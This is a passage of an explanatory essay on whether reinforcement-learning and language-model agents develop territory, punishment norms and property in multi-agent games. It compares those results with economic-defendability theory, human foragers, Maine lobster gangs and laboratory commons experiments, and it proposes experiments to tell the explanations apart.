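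The rule about firing works against territory. If a holder shoots a newcomer in good standing who enters its guarded corner, observers think less of the holder, so the community in effect protects the visitor. Shared disapproval can thus preserve a commons by keeping it open and punishing waste, without anyone owning it. Evidence that norms save orchards therefore isn't automatically evidence for norms of exclusion.

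### When language-model agents can punish

Language-model agents will punish without a bounty or built-in reputation, since they were trained on human text that describes punishment. Researchers usually test them on a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, or 1.6 in all, so the group gains 0.6 while the contributor loses 0.6. A free-rider that keeps all 20 points ends up 12 points better off than if it had contributed them. In the version with punishment, players may then give up 1 point to reduce another player's total by 3. The other three players can cancel the free-rider's advantage by giving up 4 points between them.

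In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 variants of a public goods game with 7,100 participants. Letting players punish one another raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what they had. But punishment also used up earnings, and average group earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 that everybody contributes fully. The effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent improvement to a 44 percent loss, and the best predictor of the effect was whether players could talk to one another.

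Among language-model agents, the option to punish often fails even to raise contributions. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open-weight models. In four of the nine for which a comparison was possible, the option to punish lowered last-round contributions, by as much as 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell most among the models that spent most on punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

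Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found smaller falls in all six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model family. Final contributions dropped by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens out of 20. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, final contributions rose by about 12 tokens.

Teo also found that in three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model punished low contributors instead, but its contributions still fell slightly. Some people also punish generous players, often in revenge for earlier punishment. Revenge doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because agents that had just been punished were about as likely as others to punish in the next round. Changing whether the prompt called the act a punishment, a fee or a deduction had no consistent effect.

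The contrast with people is real but easy to overstate. In the last round without punishment, Teo's human groups contributed only 3 tokens while the models contributed between 8 and 16, so the people had more room to improve. In Bin Tareaf's tests, five of eleven models were contributing 89 percent or more by the last round, so punishment could hardly have raised their contributions. Teo's program also counted any reply it couldn't parse as a decision not to punish. Both researchers used models that run on a user's own hardware and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

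Larger models differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose an institution that allowed sanctions. Groups running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94 percent of their endowment when punishment was weak and 92 percent when it was costly. Groups running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 31 percent and 17 percent in the same two conditions. A model's general readiness to cooperate seems to matter much more here than the strength of the punishment.

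Supporters of the shared-punishment view can accept these results, because they hold that a norm needs agreement about which acts deserve punishment as well as the means to punish. A group that fines its most generous members has the means without the agreement, so they would expect its contributions to fall. The results do rule out the simpler idea that language-model agents will reproduce human norms as soon as they can sanction one another.

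### From forbidden food to forbidden ground

Nearly all of these norms concern what agents eat, plant, clean or contribute, but some of the findings should carry over to trespass. Agents would have to learn to punish trespass reliably before anyone had a reason to keep out. A population with several other rules to enforce might learn this sooner. A public record of who fired at whom should help strangers learn the local boundaries.

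The classification is harder to transfer. The silly-rules game forbids everyone from eating poisonous berries and marks those who do, but stepping onto a patch is an offence only if someone else holds it. To mark trespassers in the same way, designers would first have to write a rule defining who holds each patch, and the agents would then be enforcing ownership that they had not invented.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test. A newcomer enters a small simulated community, such as a café, that has a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule. The newcomer has 200 steps to discover the rule by watching the others and noticing whom the game marks with a red cross. It must then carry out errands without breaking the rule. Twelve of the 50 rules concern access, such as a zone nobody may enter or a door nobody may use.

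Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed the errands without a violation in 69 percent of trials with access rules. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, it succeeded every time, so its difficulty was working out the rule rather than obeying it. The models learned mostly from their own penalties. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol watched other agents make 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted its theory, but gave up the theory only after it was penalized itself.

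Reinforcement learners trained from scratch on each access rule succeeded in 33 to 44 percent of trials on their training map, but in only 8 percent on a new map. They had apparently learned to avoid particular squares rather than to follow a rule about a kind of place.

Rules that treat agents differently are closer to property. NormGym has a family of eleven rules about sharing resources, some of which reserve doors or seats for one social group. Success across that family fell to 30 percent for Opus 5 and 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the family also includes rules about capacity and turn-taking, which may account for part of the drop. The other members of the community follow scripts and the game applies the penalties, so a newcomer can show that it has learned where it may not go, but it has no opportunity to punish others for going there.

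## Whether the designers supplied the territory

In NormGym, the designers wrote the rules about where newcomers may not go. No rule in the commons game names an owner, but a critic can say that its designers supplied almost everything else a territory needs. They gave the agents a beam that removes rivals, apples that stay in one place, and on some maps rooms with a single doorway. Perolat and colleagues drew these walled maps because a single entrance makes exclusion much easier. The rooms are in the same place in every round, and training lasts for thousands of rounds. With that much practice, the critic can argue, one of the agents was bound to eventually fire at whoever came through a doorway and get more apples as a result.

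Extra doorways removed the advantage of learning early to exclude others, but the critic can also explain this result, since it might only show that designers can take away an advantage they had supplied.

The reply is that nature supplies such conditions too. Animals and people hold territories only where their surroundings allow it, so if we didn't count territories that depend on their surroundings, no animal would ever have had one. It is therefore not very surprising that agents with a weapon and a doorway learn to hold ground. It would be useful to find out which conditions matter and by how much. To judge that, we need a theory that predicts where territory should appear before anyone runs the experiment.

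### When defence pays

Under a theory biologists usually call economic defendability, an animal should defend an area if it gains more from having the area to itself than it loses by keeping others out. The anthropologists Rada Dyson-Hudson and Eric Alden Smith applied the idea to people in 1978. They expected hunter-gatherers to hold territories where food is dense and predictable, because such food is easier to defend.

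The economist Harold Demsetz had made a similar argument about property in 1967, using the fur trade in eastern Canada as his main example. As long as Montagnais hunters took beaver mainly for their own use, overhunting did little harm and they had little reason to divide up the forest. Once Europeans were buying furs, beaver became worth conserving, and families began to hold separate hunting grounds. On the southwestern plains, game animals wandered far, so a boundary would have been hard to maintain and would have protected little.

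For an agent in an orchard, the theory comes down to an inequality. Defending a patch pays if:

p × (E − S) > n × c

- E is the number of apples the agent collects in a round if it has the patch to itself, and S is the number it collects if it shares.
- p is the chance that the patch will bear apples at all.
- n is the number of intruders in a round, and c is the number of apples the agent gives up to drive one out.

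Suppose that an agent collects 100 apples alone and 20 if it shares, that the patch is certain to bear, and that 50 intruders arrive. Driving one out takes time in which the agent could have picked one apple. The gain is 80 and the cost is 50, so the agent should defend. Small changes can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Gain | Cost | Does defence pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 50 | Yes |
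| More doorways, so each intruder takes twice as long to drive out | 80 | 100 | No |
| Twice as many intruders | 80 | 100 | No |
| Apples so plentiful that an agent that shares still gets 90 | 10 | 50 | No |
| Half of all patches stay bare, and the agent must guard one before it knows which kind it has | 40 | 50 | No |
| More doorways, but a patch twice as rich (200 alone, 40 shared) | 160 | 100 | Yes |

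The fourth row fits the peaceful early rounds in the orchard, when apples were plentiful. The last row is less certain than it looks, because a richer patch will probably attract more intruders.

The inequality also predicts when a holder should let others help themselves. Anthropologists call this tolerated theft. Someone with more food than they need lets others take some because guarding the surplus isn't worth the trouble. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes learners that forage by day and return to a campfire at night. For about 45,000 training iterations, they ate only what they had gathered themselves, although each had plenty of its own kind of food. Then they began to trade in pairs. Each agent drops some food, moves to its partner's square, picks up what the partner left, and goes back. Trade eventually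 settled at about 1.5 units per pair per night. Neither agent guards the food it has dropped, and neither would gain much by guarding it because both have so much left over.

### Lobster grounds and foragers

The Maine lobster fishery is a human example of the theory. According to *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine*, the state requires a licence to set traps, but a newcomer also needs to be accepted by a "harbor gang", a group of eight to about 50 boats, usually from a single town. Each gang defends an area of sea that the law doesn't recognize as its own. Its members first warn intruders, then damage or destroy their traps. This is illegal, and the victims often retaliate, so defence is risky.

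A gang gains a lot by excluding others because lobsters don't travel far. A mature lobster has an annual range of only 32 km, and according to the study, a gang can sustain and defend a lobster population within its own territory. But territories are typically smaller than 100 square miles, and a square of that size is only about 16 km across, so some of the lobsters that one gang leaves in the water must end up in another gang's traps.

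The difficulty of defending a territory also seems to matter. *Capturing the Commons*, a study of how these territories changed, reports that they used to lie fairly close to shore and that the sense of territory was weak or absent further out. The inequality would predict this if distant water is harder to watch, although lobsters may also have been less valuable or less predictable there.

Nobody designed the coast of Maine to produce territories, which supports the reply. But the fishermen already had family ties, a shared radio channel and a lifetime's experience of property, so the case can't show that the conditions would be enough without them.

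The evidence from foraging peoples is more mixed. *An Empirical Comparison of Territorial Ownership Models in Hunter-Gatherer Societies* (2014) used a large ethnographic database to compare economic defendability with a rival model, in which foragers and their resources change together. Groups were more likely to invest in owning territory if they lived at high density, got more of their diet from fishing, or had more warfare. Both models predict all three patterns, so these results don't favour either.

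Cashdan (1983), in *Territoriality Among Human Foragers*, compared four Bushman groups in southern Africa and found that the most territorial lived where resources were sparsest and most variable, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. One possible explanation is that people can exclude others with little effort by making visitors ask permission instead of patrolling a border. Parker, Parker and Codding (2019), in *When to defend?*, also conclude that defendability is a powerful idea but doesn't explain every case. They add a measure of a resource's profitability, which affects how much time people must spend foraging.

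The theory is therefore a good first guess about artificial agents, whose penalties an experimenter can set exactly. It may predict their behaviour better than people's, because the agents have fewer ways to keep others out.

### Five games that supply different amounts

The Melting Pot test games make it possible to compare worlds that supply more or less of a territory. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* includes two Territory games and three versions of Commons Harvest, an orchard game based on the one by Perolat and colleagues. All five have a beam that removes other agents. The researchers trained separate agents for a billion steps with each of three learning methods, first with selfish rewards and then with rewards shared across the group. The table gives the average score per agent in a round, with the lowest and highest of the three methods:

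| Game | What the rules supply besides the beam | Selfish agents | Agents with shared reward | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: Rooms | Payment for painted surfaces, separate rooms | 54–236 | 112–233 | 10 |
| Territory: Open | Payment for painted surfaces | 61–77 | 20–59 | 5 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | Rooms that one agent can guard | 51–99 | 17–28 | 0.3 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | Rooms that take two agents to guard | 19–21 | 20–45 | 0.2 |
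| Commons Harvest: Open | No rooms and no payment for holding ground | 16 | 51–66 | 30 |

Each method had only one training run per game, so luck may explain some of the differences between methods.

### When the rules pay for holding ground

In the Territory games, nine agents earn reward by painting blocks of wall in their own colour. In the 2021 version, once a block has been painted for 100 steps, it has a 1 percent chance per step of giving its painter a point. A block that an agent paints at the start of a 1,000-step round and keeps to the end is therefore worth about 9 points. The best score in the rooms, 236, is equivalent to holding about 26 blocks for the whole round, and the best score on the open map is equivalent to holding fewer than nine.

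These games supply far more of the territory than the commons game does. The rules record who holds each block and reward the holder, so an agent doesn't have to discover that holding ground is useful. It still has to learn what to do about its neighbours, because any agent can paint over a block. *Melting Pot 2.0* shortened the delay to 25 steps and specifies that fresh paint restarts it, so if two agents kept repainting the same block every 20 steps, neither would get any reward from it.

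Fighting is also unusually destructive. Two hits from the beam destroy a block permanently. An agent leaves the game for good after one hit in the 2021 version and two in the later one. It then earns nothing more, and all its blocks become unclaimed. Under the 2021 rules, if an agent removed a neighbour halfway through a round and immediately repainted ten of the neighbour's blocks, those blocks would earn it about 40 points over the last 400 steps.

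In hawk-dove terms, the designers attached a heavy penalty to losing a fight, which is one of the conditions a bourgeois rule needs. They also expected a particular outcome in the version with rooms, where each agent starts in its own room. They write that this arrangement "strongly suggest[s] a partition individuals could adhere to". If agents then stay at home, the critic seems right to object that the designers supplied the holdings, the borders and the rewards, and left the agents to accept or reject the division.

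Still, the agents' acceptance depended on whom they met. The researchers tested each trained population against unfamiliar agents that had learned to be aggressive. When eight selfish agents shared the rooms with one aggressor, they averaged between 128 and 186 points, depending on the learning method. A single selfish agent with eight aggressive neighbours scored between 6 and 27. An agent trained for that situation scored 273, so a high score was possible.

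The trained agents had probably learned a truce that worked among familiar neighbours and had little practice in defending themselves. Parker and Rubenstein's analysis suggested that any rule that prevents fighting carries this danger. The low scores may also reflect missed opportunities, since the best strategy among aggressors is often to move into ground left empty after a battle.

### When the rules only make defence easier

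Commons Harvest rewards agents only for apples, so an agent has to learn that holding territory is worthwhile. Apples grow back more slowly than in the commons game. The chance that an apple regrows on a given step is 2.5 percent with three or more apples nearby, 0.5 percent with two, and 0.1 percent with one. An apple with one neighbour therefore takes 1,000 steps on average to return, which is the length of a whole round.

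On the open map, selfish agents score about half as much as agents that move at random. All three learning methods end up at almost exactly 16 apples per agent, presumably because the agents strip the patches early and nothing grows back. The agents have the beam, as they did in the commons game, but their scores show no sign of the recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw. Slow regrowth may be the reason, because briefly removing a rival saves little if the apples take hundreds of steps to return.

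In the closed version, where the apples are in rooms that one agent can defend, selfish agents score three to six times as much as they do on the open map. They also outscore agents trained on the group's reward, although they do much worse than those agents on the open map. When an agent can keep its rivals out, self-interest is enough to make it conserve apples, and a shared reward may only make it harder to learn which of its actions helped. Guo and colleagues found the reverse on their two-room map in *SocialJax*, where agents trained on a shared reward easily outscored selfish ones, so the advantage of selfishness depends on the setup or the learning method.

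In the closed rooms, four selfish agents also kept between 65 and 87 percent of their usual score when they joined twelve unfamiliar agents that fired readily. Agents trained on shared reward scored less than 5 points each. A truce among familiar agents could hardly explain this result, so the selfish agents had probably learned active defence. The comparison with the Territory games is imperfect, because an agent removed from Commons Harvest comes back and can try again.

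The partnership version best answers the critic. It also has a beam, walls and apples that stay put, but each room has two entrances instead of one, so two agents must guard it together. Selfish agents score about 20, barely more than on the open map, so a weapon, walls and a fixed resource are not enough to produce territory. The extra entrance makes the difference, as the inequality would predict for an agent that has to defend alone.

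Two agents could share the work, but each would have to trust the other to guard its door and leave enough apples. The designers needed some trustworthy partners for their tests, but could not get agents to learn this behaviour on their own. They therefore supplied a border through the reward, penalizing agents in training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. The agents came to treat the line like a wall, and each learned to guard one door and harvest only its own half. They kept to their halves in the tests, where crossing no longer carried a penalty.

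Lobster gangs manage this kind of joint defence with dozens of boats. The Max Planck Society's article *The cultural evolution of collective property rights* describes a simulation that suggests how human groups might develop it. In the simulation, groups had to secure their borders before rules about harvesting could evolve inside them, and support for both kinds of rule rose and fell in cycles. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports the same order for a single agent, which learns restraint more easily once it has learned to keep others out. In a room with two doors, neither agent can take that first step alone, because securing the border requires both of them.

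The closed game is weaker evidence in its later version, because two of the seven agents start each round inside the defensible rooms. So the designers supply the first holders as well as the doors. But they don't force the agents to fire. The agents could take turns harvesting instead, which the researchers say could yield as much with less inequality, though they have never seen agents learn to do this spontaneously.

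### Holding a place without a weapon

A more direct answer to the critic is to study agents that cannot attack, as De Mulatier, Pinneri and colleagues did in *Competing for Resources* (2021). Their agents choose among several resources with different payoffs, and only one agent can use a resource at a time. An agent that tries an occupied resource has to look for another and loses something by doing so.

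When there were few agents relative to the available resources, they all earned the same on average, though different agents used different sets of resources. When the system was overcrowded, some agents earned more than others by establishing themselves on a resource with a medium payoff. De Mulatier and colleagues loosely call them "property owners". In the simulations, these agents gained their position through luck early in learning.

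Occupation alone can keep others away. Suppose four agents choose between one resource worth 10, one worth 6, and several worth 1. An agent that finds its first choice taken loses 1 while searching and settles for a resource worth 1, for a net gain of 0. Three of the agents always try the best resource first and are equally likely to get it, so they average 10/3, or about 3.3. The fourth always goes straight to the resource worth 6 and gets it.

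If one of the three tried the medium resource instead, it would arrive first only half the time and average 3, so it does slightly better by staying away. The fourth agent has no reason to move either, since joining the crowd at the best resource would earn it less than 6. One agent now has a place to itself, even though no agent has driven another out. The others avoid that place because they expect to find it taken. The owners may settle on medium resources because the best one attracts too many rivals for any agent to keep.

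The critic can answer that the rule of one agent at a time serves the same purpose as the beam. Whoever arrives first is completely safe until it leaves, which is more protection than any agent has in the orchard. That is a fair point about a single visit, but the rule doesn't reserve the resource for the same agent next time. The rule also can't by itself explain the lasting differences between agents, because it applies equally whether or not the system is crowded, and those differences appeared only with crowding.

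### Separating the conditions

The existing experiments change too many things at once to settle the dispute. The Territory games differ from Commons Harvest in their rewards as well as their weapons, and De Mulatier and colleagues' agents don't live in an orchard. Perolat and colleagues varied the walls and, in a separate run, disabled the beam. A better test would keep the apples and the selfish reward the same and vary three conditions independently:

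- **The cost of defence.** The game could deduct nothing, one apple or five apples each time an agent keeps another out.
- **The shape of the space.** The same patch could have one doorway, three doorways or no walls.
- **The means of exclusion.** Agents could have a beam, the ability to block a doorway by standing in it, a rule that nobody else can pick from an occupied tree, or no means at all.

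This gives 36 combinations. Each would need many training runs because early luck matters so much. Each agent would also need its own neural network, so that one could learn to exclude before the others. The experimenters should also record where agents go and which ones turn back.

They could also work out the predictions beforehand. Training one agent alone in the patch would show how much reward exclusive use brings. Training a group that cannot exclude anyone would show how much an agent gets by sharing and how often others enter. Both sides of the inequality can be calculated from these figures, the penalty for each exclusion and the picking time it takes up.

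If the critic is right, territories should appear wherever agents have both a beam and a single doorway, and rarely anywhere else. Increasing what agents lose by defending should make little difference. If the theory of defence is right, agents with a beam and a perfect doorway should stop defending once they lose more than they gain by it, and agents on open ground should start defending if they lose little enough by excluding others. The change should come at roughly the same ratio of gain to loss whether agents exclude others by firing, blocking or occupying.

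## Whether a defended territory is property

An agent has a territory if it defends a patch whenever doing so is worthwhile. Whether the patch is also its property depends on whether other agents respect its claim without being forced to, and whether bystanders object to trespass. Several experiments with reinforcement learners have tested part of this, but none has tested all of it.

### What agents in the orchard could see

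The only armed agent in the commons game held the clearest territory found so far. Perolat and colleagues never disarmed it after training, so nobody knows how long the other agents would have stayed away if they had.

The holder's identity can't have mattered much, because the agents looked alike. Each agent saw itself as blue and the others as red, so an unarmed agent couldn't tell the armed one from the ten other unarmed ones by sight. It could learn that one part of the map was dangerous, or perhaps that a red square in that part was dangerous.

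The agents also had no memory of earlier steps. Each chose its action from the current image alone, and the image doesn't show who arrived first. They therefore couldn't follow the bourgeois strategy in its usual form. Position might have served as a substitute, for example if they gave way to whichever agent was deeper inside a walled room. This limits the commons game's value as evidence for an ownership convention based on who arrived first.

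The eleven unarmed agents couldn't enforce another agent's claim either. On the walled maps every agent had a beam, but a bystander's shot at an intruder would be hard to interpret. Removing any neighbour leaves more apples for the shooter, so the bystander might have fired only to get more apples.

### Yielding to a particular agent

Agents that can recognise each other may stay out of a place because they defer to the agent that is usually there. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) studies deference in a game where agents perceive only which agent they are facing.

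The game, Chicken Coop, has six agents. In each episode the game sorts them into random pairs. Each agent sees its opponent's number and plays hawk or dove once:

- A hawk that meets a dove gains 5, and the dove loses 2.
- Two doves get nothing.
- Two hawks lose 10 each.

An agent does best by playing dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove, so each pair has two stable outcomes, which differ only in who yields. There is no territory to defend, and neither agent arrives first. Each agent has its own neural network and learns only from its own reward.

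Rachum and colleagues measured yielding by how often each agent in a pair played hawk against the other. If the two rates differed by more than 0.55, they counted the agent with the higher rate as dominant. For example, if A plays hawk in 90 percent of its meetings with B, and B plays hawk in 10 percent, the difference is 0.8 and A counts as dominant.

The 300 trained populations settled on 248 different hierarchies out of 32,768 possible ones, and no hierarchy appeared in more than three populations. The game gives no agent an advantage, so early luck must have decided which agents ranked highest. Each population then kept its hierarchy, although in preliminary runs with faster learning, agents held a rank for a while and then shifted to another.

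Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a separate coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, about 98 percent of hierarchies would contain one. The outcome in one pair must therefore influence the outcomes in others. An agent that wins its early meetings probably becomes bolder towards everyone.

The hierarchies depended on agents recognizing their opponents. Dominance weakened as Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's identifying number with a random one in more of the meetings.

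They also tested whether a hierarchy could persist after some of the agents that formed it were replaced. They substituted untrained newcomers for some agents in a trained population, gave each newcomer the number of the agent it replaced, and then trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relationships with one another matched the original hierarchy in a median of 80 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

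Experienced agents could cause this even though none takes part when two newcomers meet. An experienced agent plays hawk against newcomers whose numbers belonged to agents it used to dominate, and yields to those whose numbers belonged to agents that used to dominate it. The newcomers it yields to presumably become bolder and the others more timid, and they carry this into their meetings with each other. In a strict ranking of six, half of all newcomer pairs have at least one of the two experienced agents ranked between them. If those pairs always kept the original order and the rest did so half the time, the match would average 75 percent, close to the result.

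Rachum and colleagues describe every agent above the lowest rank as an enforcer that punishes disobedience. But an agent punishes only opponents that challenge it directly. It never sees other agents play each other, so it can't object when one of them refuses to yield. A group can evidently pass on a stable pattern of yielding without any exclusion norm.

Deference to rank among these agents could look like respect for property. Suppose they lived in an orchard and the top-ranked agent spent most of its time in the north-west corner. The others would give way wherever they met it, and would soon stop going to that corner. An experimenter who tracked positions would see a corner with one holder, no trespassers and almost no shots fired. But if the top-ranked agent moved to the south-east, the others would leave the south-east too, and a low-ranking agent that settled in the north-west would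 quickly lose it.

If the agents instead respected whoever held a patch, the top-ranked agent would turn back at the edge of a low-ranking agent's patch. This is the most informative behavior an experimenter could look for, because the top-ranked agent has the least reason to avoid a fight. The dominant macaques likewise held back when a weaker animal was holding an object it could carry off.

### Food left on the ground

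The learners in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trade food around a campfire at night. They can recognise each other and have a memory, but they have no weapon. An agent earns 1 point per step when it eats both fruit and greens, but 0.1 when it has only one kind. No action lets an agent take what another is carrying, so others can take food only when an agent drops it to trade.

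To see how the agents react to cheating, the researchers took control of one agent at a time and made it cheat its usual partner. It either took back its own food after the partner had put some down or went for the partner's food without offering any. They tried this with every pair in four training runs, and every partner took its food back before the cheat could reach it, because partners always stood at least a square apart.

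This defence is stronger than the immediate loss would explain. An agent loses about half a point when it is cheated and gains about 4.5 from a completed exchange. Agents may have learned to defend so strictly because a partner has no reason to trade for food that it can get for nothing.

Outsiders had much more success. Agents that the researchers sent to interfere with the other pair stole food from seven pairs out of eight. Some pairs ignored the thief. Others refused to start trading while an outsider stood next to them, or stopped for good after one theft. A pair might be careful around one outsider and let another steal freely. A claim of ownership is supposed to hold against everyone, so this inconsistent defence looks more like the result of experience with particular thieves.

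In a fifth training run, one agent gave another food to keep it away. The three agents are called Pink, Orange and Blue here, after their colours on the screen. Pink had greens to trade and Blue had fruit. Orange had been sharing Blue's fruit patch. Pink learned to drop some greens at a distance from Blue, and while Orange went to collect them, Pink and Blue traded without interference. When the researchers stopped Pink from leaving this bait, Orange moved into the squares that the other two needed and took the fruit that Blue put down.

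The researchers compare this to tolerated theft, because Pink gives up food to avoid losing something worth more. Orange stays out of the exchange without being hit or chased, but it isn't respecting anyone's claim, since it stays out only as long as it gets something in return. The fourth agent has both kinds of food and little need to trade, and it plays no part in the dispute.

So these agents protect their goods by watching them. This doesn't show whether a partner would hold back if the owner couldn't watch. Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), who compared great apes with children, distinguish respect for what another individual controls from respect for what it owns. They mainly tested whether individuals left a partner's food alone when the partner couldn't control it. An experimenter could test the campfire agents in a similar way by freezing one just after it drops its food, when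 a selfish partner would have every reason to take all of it.

### Barter with the thieves removed

Other learning agents trade with strangers and never have anything stolen. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained apple farmers and banana farmers. Each kind of farmer was good at producing one fruit but got 8 points for eating the other and 1 for eating its own. The agents learned to specialise and trade. Apples became cheaper when apple trees were more common, and on some maps a few agents became merchants, carrying fruit to places where they could trade it for more.

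This might seem to show that selfish learners can develop an economy based on property. But the rules of the game already protect whatever an agent is carrying:

- Picked fruit goes into the agent's own inventory, and no other agent has an action that removes it.
- Agents trade by displaying offers, such as two apples for one banana. The game cancels any offer that an agent can't cover.
- When two agents within four squares of each other display compatible offers, the game swaps the goods in a single step, so neither can run off without paying.
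- If both have offered more than the other asked for, the game exchanges only the smallest amounts that satisfy them both.

The trees belong to nobody, but the rules give an agent some protection while it uses one, because two agents can't stand on the same square. An apple farmer needs 20 steps on average to pick a banana tree, and nobody else can use the tree while the farmer stands there.

Johanson and colleagues also tried versions without the protected swap, in which an agent could only drop fruit on the ground or hand it to the nearest agent. The agents almost immediately stopped using these actions. Theft was now possible, but the main obstacle may have been that an agent that has just dropped an apple does best in the short run by picking it up and eating it, and a trade requires a nearby agent to resist the same temptation at the same moment. The campfire agents did learn to trade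 by dropping food, after spending long idle nights next to the same partners.

The bartering agents cannot take each other's fruit, so their behaviour is good evidence of what selfish learners do with secure holdings but no evidence of how holdings become secure.

### People in the same kind of commons

Human participants in a very similar game divided the space into areas almost at once. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), people harvested a renewable resource in real time over three rounds, and it stayed open to everyone throughout. Groups that couldn't communicate used it up rapidly, round after round, while groups that could talk face to face informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly.

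Some participants had previously taken part in an experiment with private plots. They were better at making rules, but they copied the plots they already knew. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well, but came up with a wider variety of rules.

Learners in the commons game can't agree on a border, explain it to a latecomer or complain when someone crosses it. They also lack a lifetime's experience of fences. They have only the beam and thousands of rounds to learn what it does. Their inability to talk is probably the biggest difference from people. The headline *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) sums up later experiments by a team that included Ostrom, a Nobel laureate.

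A companion experiment, reported in *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), shows how people treated private plots when they couldn't talk. It put 165 students into groups of five. Each student moved an avatar over a grid and collected tokens worth one cent. In the first round the average group stripped the grid in 82 seconds, and each student collected about 180 tokens. They could have collected about 540 each if they had shown restraint.

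Before the second round, some groups could vote on private plots. Each student who voted in favour had to pay 50 tokens, and the rule needed three of five votes to pass. Nine of 20 groups adopted it. The software then drew a border around each student's fifth of the grid, but students could still take tokens from other plots. The computer had a 10 percent chance of catching each theft. The fine was 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that.

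A student who had never been caught could expect to gain half a token from each theft, since the token was worth 1 and the expected fine was 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Yet 30 percent of the students with plots never stole anything. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a respected claim, because trespass was possible and slightly profitable. The evidence is still weak, since some students may not have worked out the odds or may have been busy on their own plots. The students who stole mostly took tokens just across the border, and they stole more when the neighbour's plot was fuller than their own. They didn't tend to steal back from people who had stolen from them.

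In the third round the experimenters restored open access. The results for the nine groups that had voted for plots were:

| Round | Rule | Tokens per group | Seconds until the grid was bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open access | 892 | 81 |
| 2 | Private plots | 1,390 | 290 |
| 3 | Open access | 1,002 | 138 |

Most of the gain disappeared when the rule ended. Students who had voted for the plots seem to have kept harvesting cautiously, and those who had voted against the plots took advantage of their restraint.

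### Habit or recognition

One could conclude from this evidence that property is only defended territory plus habit. A holder drives intruders out until they stop coming, and then it rarely needs to fight. The hierarchies in Chicken Coop show that newcomers can pick up an established pattern of yielding. Köster and colleagues concluded from their berry-planting learners that habit may support some conventions without explicit reasoning. People don't usually reason about ownership when they walk past a neighbour's gate, either. The students' restraint also mostly vanished once the computer stopped protecting their plots, so it seems unfair to require a learner to keep respecting a claim that nothing enforces.

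The opposing conclusion is that property needs recognition, which no learner has shown. If a farmer sells a field on Monday, the neighbours treat the buyer as its owner on Tuesday, although they have never fought the buyer. They also leave the field alone while its owner is away. Neither a habit of avoiding a place nor a habit of avoiding a particular agent explains both behaviours, because the first doesn't depend on who holds the place and the second doesn't stay with the land. On this view, the students in the third round of the experiment responded within minutes because they understood that, under open access, picking tokens on a neighbour's former plot was no longer theft. A learner would have had to discover the change by trial and error.

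No reinforcement learner in these experiments has shown property in the strict sense, but most had no chance to. The learners in the commons game couldn't tell one another apart, those in Chicken Coop had no ground to hold, and the bartering agents couldn't steal.

The two positions may also be closer than they look. A learner that met many different holders in many different places might acquire a habit of keeping out of any place where somebody had settled. That habit would apply to a new holder straight away, much as the neighbours' respect transfers to the buyer. The learners that Foley and colleagues studied already behaved differently at home and when visiting, whoever the opponent was. The important question is therefore which feature of the situation the habit responds to, and an experiment can answer it.

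### Tests that could decide it

An experimenter would begin with agents that can recognise each other and remember who was where, and train them until one holds a corner that the rest avoid. The possible reasons for avoiding it predict different reactions to three changes:

| Why the others stay out | A low-ranking agent takes over the corner | The old holder settles somewhere new | Long after the beam is disabled |
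|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of being hit | Stay out if the new holder fires | Stay out if it fires there | Enter |
| Habit of avoiding the place | Stay out at first | Enter | Enter |
| Deference to the old holder | Enter | Stay out | Enter |
| Respect for whoever holds the ground | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out |

Changing the agents' colours at random in every round would be another way to detect deference. It should eliminate deference, as hiding the opponent's number did in Chicken Coop, but not a general rule about occupied ground.

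The agents must keep learning after the beam is disabled, because agents that can't learn would stay out forever even if they didn't respect the holder's claim. The experimenter also has to wait long enough for the agents to learn that raids are now safe. Suppose an agent can get 2 apples outside the corner and values a raid at 0, because the holder has always hit it. With the beam disabled, a raid brings 6 apples. If each raid moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards 6, the estimate passes 2 on the fourth raid. An agent that strays in by accident once in 20 rounds would then otherwise keep away for about 80 rounds after the beam was disabled. Its staying out would need some other explanation only if it continued after many successful raids.

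An experimenter could test how general the rule is by bringing a stranger into the orchard, an agent from a population that had its own territories on a different map. If the stranger turned back at an occupied corner before anyone had fired at it, it must have learned something about holders in general. The experimenter could also make the stranger the holder and see whether the locals left it alone.

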